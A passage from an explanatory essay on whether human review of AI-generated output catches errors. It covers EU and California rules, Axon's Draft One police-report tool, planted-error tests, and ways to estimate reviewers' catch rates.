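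Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the most serious harm.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

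The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and is based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

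Under official guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" at the end. The guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), say a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. If European law had covered the batch denials reported at Cigna, they would probably have counted as solely automated.

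In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply even when a bank employee makes the final choice.

It is still unclear how much influence a reviewer needs to have. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that the law does not fully define meaningful intervention. Approval rates can't show whether intervention is meaningful, since a clerk who rejects ten of 100 recommendations at random has plenty of influence but exercises no judgement.

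Regulators have become more doubtful about human review as a safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concluded in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that just including a person in the process is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) lists conditions for effective oversight, including the authority to override the system without fear of repercussions and access to the information needed to judge its output. A checklist from EDPS (2026) adds that riskier uses need more formal and robust oversight. An organisation could probably document its training, lines of authority and procedures in full and still not know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

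### California's rule on police reports

California's Senate Bill 524 regulates official police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, the report must disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

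The signature is weak evidence of checking, since doctors and at least one judge have signed AI-written text with errors that a check would have found. The stored draft is more useful because an auditor could compare it with the camera footage to find the errors, then look at the final report to see which ones the officer corrected. This would measure the share of errors that officers catch in real work. But the law doesn't require anyone to make the comparison. EFF, an American digital rights group, also notes that California exempts police narratives from its public records law, so outside researchers would depend on police agencies or courts for access.

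The requirement to keep drafts conflicted with the design of Draft One, a leading product in this market made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report for the officer to edit. When EFF investigated in July 2025, Draft One did not save its drafts. EFF quotes an Axon product manager as saying this was by design, to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a newer option to keep the original draft, which is off by default. Police forces in states that don't require them to keep drafts may therefore still have no record of what officers changed.

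Utah passed a milder law the same year. According to EFF, officers there must disclose the use of AI and certify that they checked the report for accuracy.

### Whether review rules legitimise faulty systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and government at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. They rely on people to oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because they appear to provide a safeguard but don't. When something goes wrong, the employee who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame, while the agency that chose the system and the company that sold it avoid responsibility.

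Axon's Draft One shows how responsibility can fall on the reviewer. Before submitting a report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon's audit log records this as signing a "liability disclosure". Yet under the default permissions for a newly created user role, officers can generate a draft from a video's transcript but can't watch the video. They can still check the draft against their memory of the incident, but a department that keeps this default prevents them from using the best source for checking it.

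Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its planned human oversight works, and the public would have a say before adoption. EFF reports a simpler institutional measure in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The prosecutor's office there refuses police narratives written with AI assistance, so it doesn't depend on how carefully each officer edits them.

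One reply to Green is that review makes a named person answerable. The Georgia Supreme Court could suspend Deborah Leslie because the brief with the invented cases was hers, and Australia's employment department could ask Deloitte for money back. If no one had been responsible for the text, neither would have had such an obvious person or firm to pursue. But this supports having a responsible person more than it shows that the person will find errors.

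Appeals are a stronger defence against errors than routine review. A routine reviewer has to look for an unknown error in a file that probably contains none, while someone who appeals can tell the reviewer where to look, for example by saying "that isn't my income". In terms of the cost-benefit formula, an appealed decision is more likely to contain an error, and checking it takes less effort and is more likely to succeed. But appeals help only people who learn about the decision, realise that it is wrong and have time to object.

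Review can also work well under the right conditions, as it did for the transcriptionists in the study by Zhou and colleagues, whose whole job was to correct doctors' dictated notes. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review. This suggests that some failures come from working conditions, and that more time might prevent some of them.

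A weak review can do good or harm, depending on what would have happened without it. Suppose an AI system makes 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000, and reviewers catch a third of them, leaving 67. If the agency would have used the system anyway, review spares 33 people a wrong decision. But if the promise of review persuaded the agency to replace staff who made only 50 wrong decisions per 1,000, 17 more people receive one. We can't tell from Green's survey of policies how often the second situation occurs, but his demand for evidence is sensible in both, because an agency that knew its reviewers caught only a third of errors could have done this calculation before buying the system.

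### Planting errors in live work

Airports have planted test items in screeners' real work for decades. Software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed it. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get feedback on their misses, which they seldom get when they miss a real weapon.

There is laboratory evidence that this combination can raise the catch rate. In a 2007 follow-up to their work on rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to miss fewer of them. Most failed, but a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people got full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept finding more of the rare targets for a while, even without feedback. They had become more willing to report a target, rather than better at seeing one, so they also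 raised more false alarms. A false alarm leads to a bag search at an airport, and might lead to a phone call to a patient in a clinic.

Planted errors also change the reviewer's incentives. Suppose a reviewer bears 100 minutes of the loss from each missed error, and a ten-minute check finds 70% of errors. If 4% of documents contain an error, a check saves the reviewer an average of 2.8 minutes (0.04 × 0.7 × 100), less than the time it takes. Now suppose the employer plants errors in another 5% of documents, and anyone who misses one must attend 210 minutes of retraining. Checking then saves a further 7.35 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.7 × 210), for a total of 10.15 minutes, slightly more than the check takes.

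Draft One has an optional setting that plants errors in police reports. Examples in Axon's guide include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. The officer can't submit the report or copy the full draft until these sentences are gone. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying of this setting that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it."

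An officer can find and delete a planted squirrel by skimming the draft, without checking its accuracy or noticing that it attributes a threat to the wrong man. The setting is also a poor measure of attention because the software blocks the report until every planted error is gone, which makes the final catch rate always 100%. A department would need to know how many planted errors remained when the officer first tried to submit the report, and the audit entries in Axon's guide don't include that. The block can also fail. According to EFF, Axon told one police department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

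A second optional setting requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the lowest threshold in a 400-word report by rearranging 40 words. An officer with an accurate draft would have to make pointless changes. An edit quota could easily make officers spend more time on a draft without catching more of its errors, as the physicians' edits in the simulation by Biro and colleagues suggest. Axon's guide gives no results for either setting.

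Planting plausible errors, such as a wrong street or dose, would test whether reviewers check the text, but a missed error could end up in court or in a patient's record. The software could correct the text after the officer signs, but then the officer would have sworn to a different document from the one on file. It would be safer to hold the report, show the officer what they missed and ask for a new signature. That takes staff time for every miss, and someone has to keep inventing new errors because reviewers will learn to spot the old ones.

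### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Another measure is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI system's. They have to think about the case, and they can then look more closely where the two answers differ.

A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think*, gives this design some support. It tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI suggestion, including asking for an initial decision, with 199 participants. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the measure may be least effective for the reviewers who most need it.

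Making a yes-or-no decision before seeing the AI's answer takes a few extra seconds or minutes. Doing the same for a long draft could take as long as working without AI, since a doctor who writes a letter to check the AI's letter saves no time. It might be quicker for the doctor to note the diagnosis, the drugs and the next step before opening the draft. These notes would be particularly useful for catching omissions, but less useful for checking details the doctor didn't think to write down.

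Stanley gives another reason to ask for the person's account first when the document is a police report. Stanley argues that seeing a recording can change what an officer remembers, so a report drafted from the footage may repeat the footage instead of adding the officer's memory as separate evidence. Stanley suggests that officers dictate their own account, which software could transcribe and tidy up while the department keeps the audio. Axon's Draft One lets officers add details by voice or keyboard before it writes the report, but Axon says it does not store what they add.

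Requiring reviewers to write their own answer first can also become a formality. A reviewer in a hurry can type "no concerns" every time and then accept the AI answer. Conscientious reviewers could become slower to give up an answer once they have written it down, even when the AI system is right. The fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues already gave too much weight to their own opinions.

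### Linking each claim to its source

Links to the exact passage behind each claim make checking faster. If each link in the manager's supplier report went straight to the right sentence and a check took 20 seconds, checking all 75 citations would take 25 minutes instead of two and a half hours. The error rate at which checking becomes worth the time would also fall to a sixth, from 4.8% in the earlier example to 0.8%.

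Several research tools work this way. One of them, Traceable Texts, links phrases in an AI summary to the matching phrases in the source (described in Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026, *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*). Its designers tested it in a small study with patients' medical records. Readers answered questions faster, and they also answered more accurately when the summary contained a hallucination. This is better evidence than the studies of citation layouts, which recorded clicks and hovering but not whether people noticed errors.

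Readers can also treat a link as a substitute for checking. Sarkar and colleagues warn that if a tool labels a claim "supported", readers may not ask how the source supports it. They give the example of a company report and the question "Is Acme doing well?" An answer could correctly link to the revenue growth and to the words "strong performance", but the AI system would still have to judge whether those facts mean Acme is doing well, and the links don't show that judgement. Sarkar and colleagues propose labels that distinguish a direct quotation from a paraphrase or an inference, so that readers know which claims to check most carefully, but they report no trial of these labels.

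The opposite approach is to mark what has no source. Sarkar and colleagues mention the tool InkSync, which highlights text that seems to introduce new information and prompts the user to verify it. The reader then has a few sentences to check instead of 75 links. But neither approach shows readers what the AI system left out, since an omitted fact has no sentence to link or highlight.

### Rotating reviewers, limiting load and asking for fewer decisions

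If attention fades over a long session, shorter sessions should help. For this reason, European aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. For AI output, Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing an "AI skeptic" each week, and occasionally bringing in outside experts, because familiarity makes reviewers complacent. Coney cites no trial of these measures in the article.

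Arranging work to limit the effects of fatigue may not improve review. In England, two people usually read each mammogram. In a trial covering about 1.2 million women, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested having the second reader go through each batch in reverse order, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's images. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% without it, which is no real difference. Fatigue may not have been much of a problem to begin with, because the readers were specialists and most batches were short, with a median of 35 women. People who approve hundreds of AI actions a day may benefit more from such a change, but an organisation shouldn't assume that they will.

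If an organisation limits reviewers to 20 reports a day instead of 40, it needs twice as many reviewers or has to produce half as many reports. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an AI system that prepares loan documents in three minutes but leaves a person with 11 hours of verification, which is worse than doing the work by hand. Rotating reviewers costs less, but a newcomer doesn't know which mistakes the tool tends to make.

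An organisation can also ask reviewers for fewer decisions and give them more time for each. Someone with 200 approvals to make in 400 minutes has two minutes for each. If 180 of them are low-risk and can go through without review, the other 20 get 20 minutes each. The catch rate for the 180 falls to zero, so this works only if the organisation has sorted them correctly. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than single commands, which suggests that people engage more with larger choices. But those records don't include a catch rate, and a programmer who approves a sensible plan may never see a dangerous command used to carry it out.

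### Automated checks that pass on only the doubtful items

Software can check every AI output, let the apparently safe ones through and send the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI drafts are faulty, and that the check flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then gets about 88 drafts, of which 40 are faulty. This raises the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 45% and gives the reviewer more than 11 times as long for each draft. If the reviewer catches 70% of the faulty drafts in this smaller set, 28 of the original 50 are stopped, compared with 20 if the reviewer had read all 1,000 and caught 40% of the faulty ones.

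Of the measures to improve review, sorting cases by risk has the best trial results. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, while in the comparison group two radiologists read everything. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms hardly rose. The radiologists also saw the software's scores and marks on the images, so the results can't all be credited to the sorting. Dividing the work in a similar way raised accuracy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

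In the Swedish trial and the fact-checking experiment, people still examined the evidence themselves, either an image or a statement they could look up. A person who receives an AI draft with an AI verdict attached may not examine the evidence. In a 2023 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 80 online workers checked facts using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Workers who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Radiologists have had a similar problem with older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In a 2004 British experiment, readers who used such software were much less likely than readers without it to recognise cancers it had failed to mark.

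The check also limits what review can achieve, because reviewers never see the drafts it passes. In the example above, ten of those drafts were faulty. An organisation can estimate how many faulty drafts pass only by having people examine a random sample of the passed drafts. Since about 1% of these are faulty, the auditors will again be looking for rare errors, and will need short sessions and full access to the sources.

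### Finding out whether a review is nominal

The easiest test of whether staff read reports uses records that most organisations already have. If staff approve 10,000-word reports four minutes after opening them, the organisation can conclude, without planting errors, that they aren't reading them in full. But in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones, so a long review may still miss every error.

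The main measure is the catch rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and estimating it precisely takes many planted errors. Suppose an organisation plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 10. The estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%, so the organisation can't tell whether its reviewers catch most errors or miss most of them. With 100 planted errors and 50 caught, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% from one year to the next, the organisation would need to plant more than 90 errors each year.

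Most organisations could reach these numbers for a department but not for each person. EFF reports that the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida identified more than 3,000 reports written with Draft One between December 2024 and March 2025. Planting errors in 2% of 3,000 reports would give 60 errors, and if officers caught half, the interval for the catch rate would run from about 38% to 62%. Divided among 60 officers, that is one error each, which is too few to show much about whether a particular officer reads carefully. If the department disciplined officers based on these results, who was punished would depend mostly on chance.

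A single catch rate can also mislead if the planted errors are too easy. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most altered digits but missed most errors that involved applying a rule. An organisation should plant the kinds of error its AI system makes, including omissions, and report the catch rate for each kind separately. It should also count how many sound documents reviewers reject, because reviewers can raise their catch rate just by being more suspicious. Finally, it should plant some of the same errors in documents written by people to find out whether a poor result has anything to do with AI.

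Organisations that can't plant errors can estimate how many their reviewers miss by having two people review the same documents independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 30 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 50 altogether. The two reviewers found 38 different errors between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's, but a fluently written fabrication that one reviewer misses will probably get past the other too. The true catch rate is therefore likely to be below 60%, with more than 12 errors remaining.

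Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are and comparing this with how many errors they caught. High confidence with a low catch rate is a warning sign. The organisation should also track what happens when a reviewer objects. If managers usually overrule objections, or if objecting takes much more work than approving, reviewers may find errors and let them through anyway. A test that records only whether reviewers noticed the errors would then overstate how well the review works.
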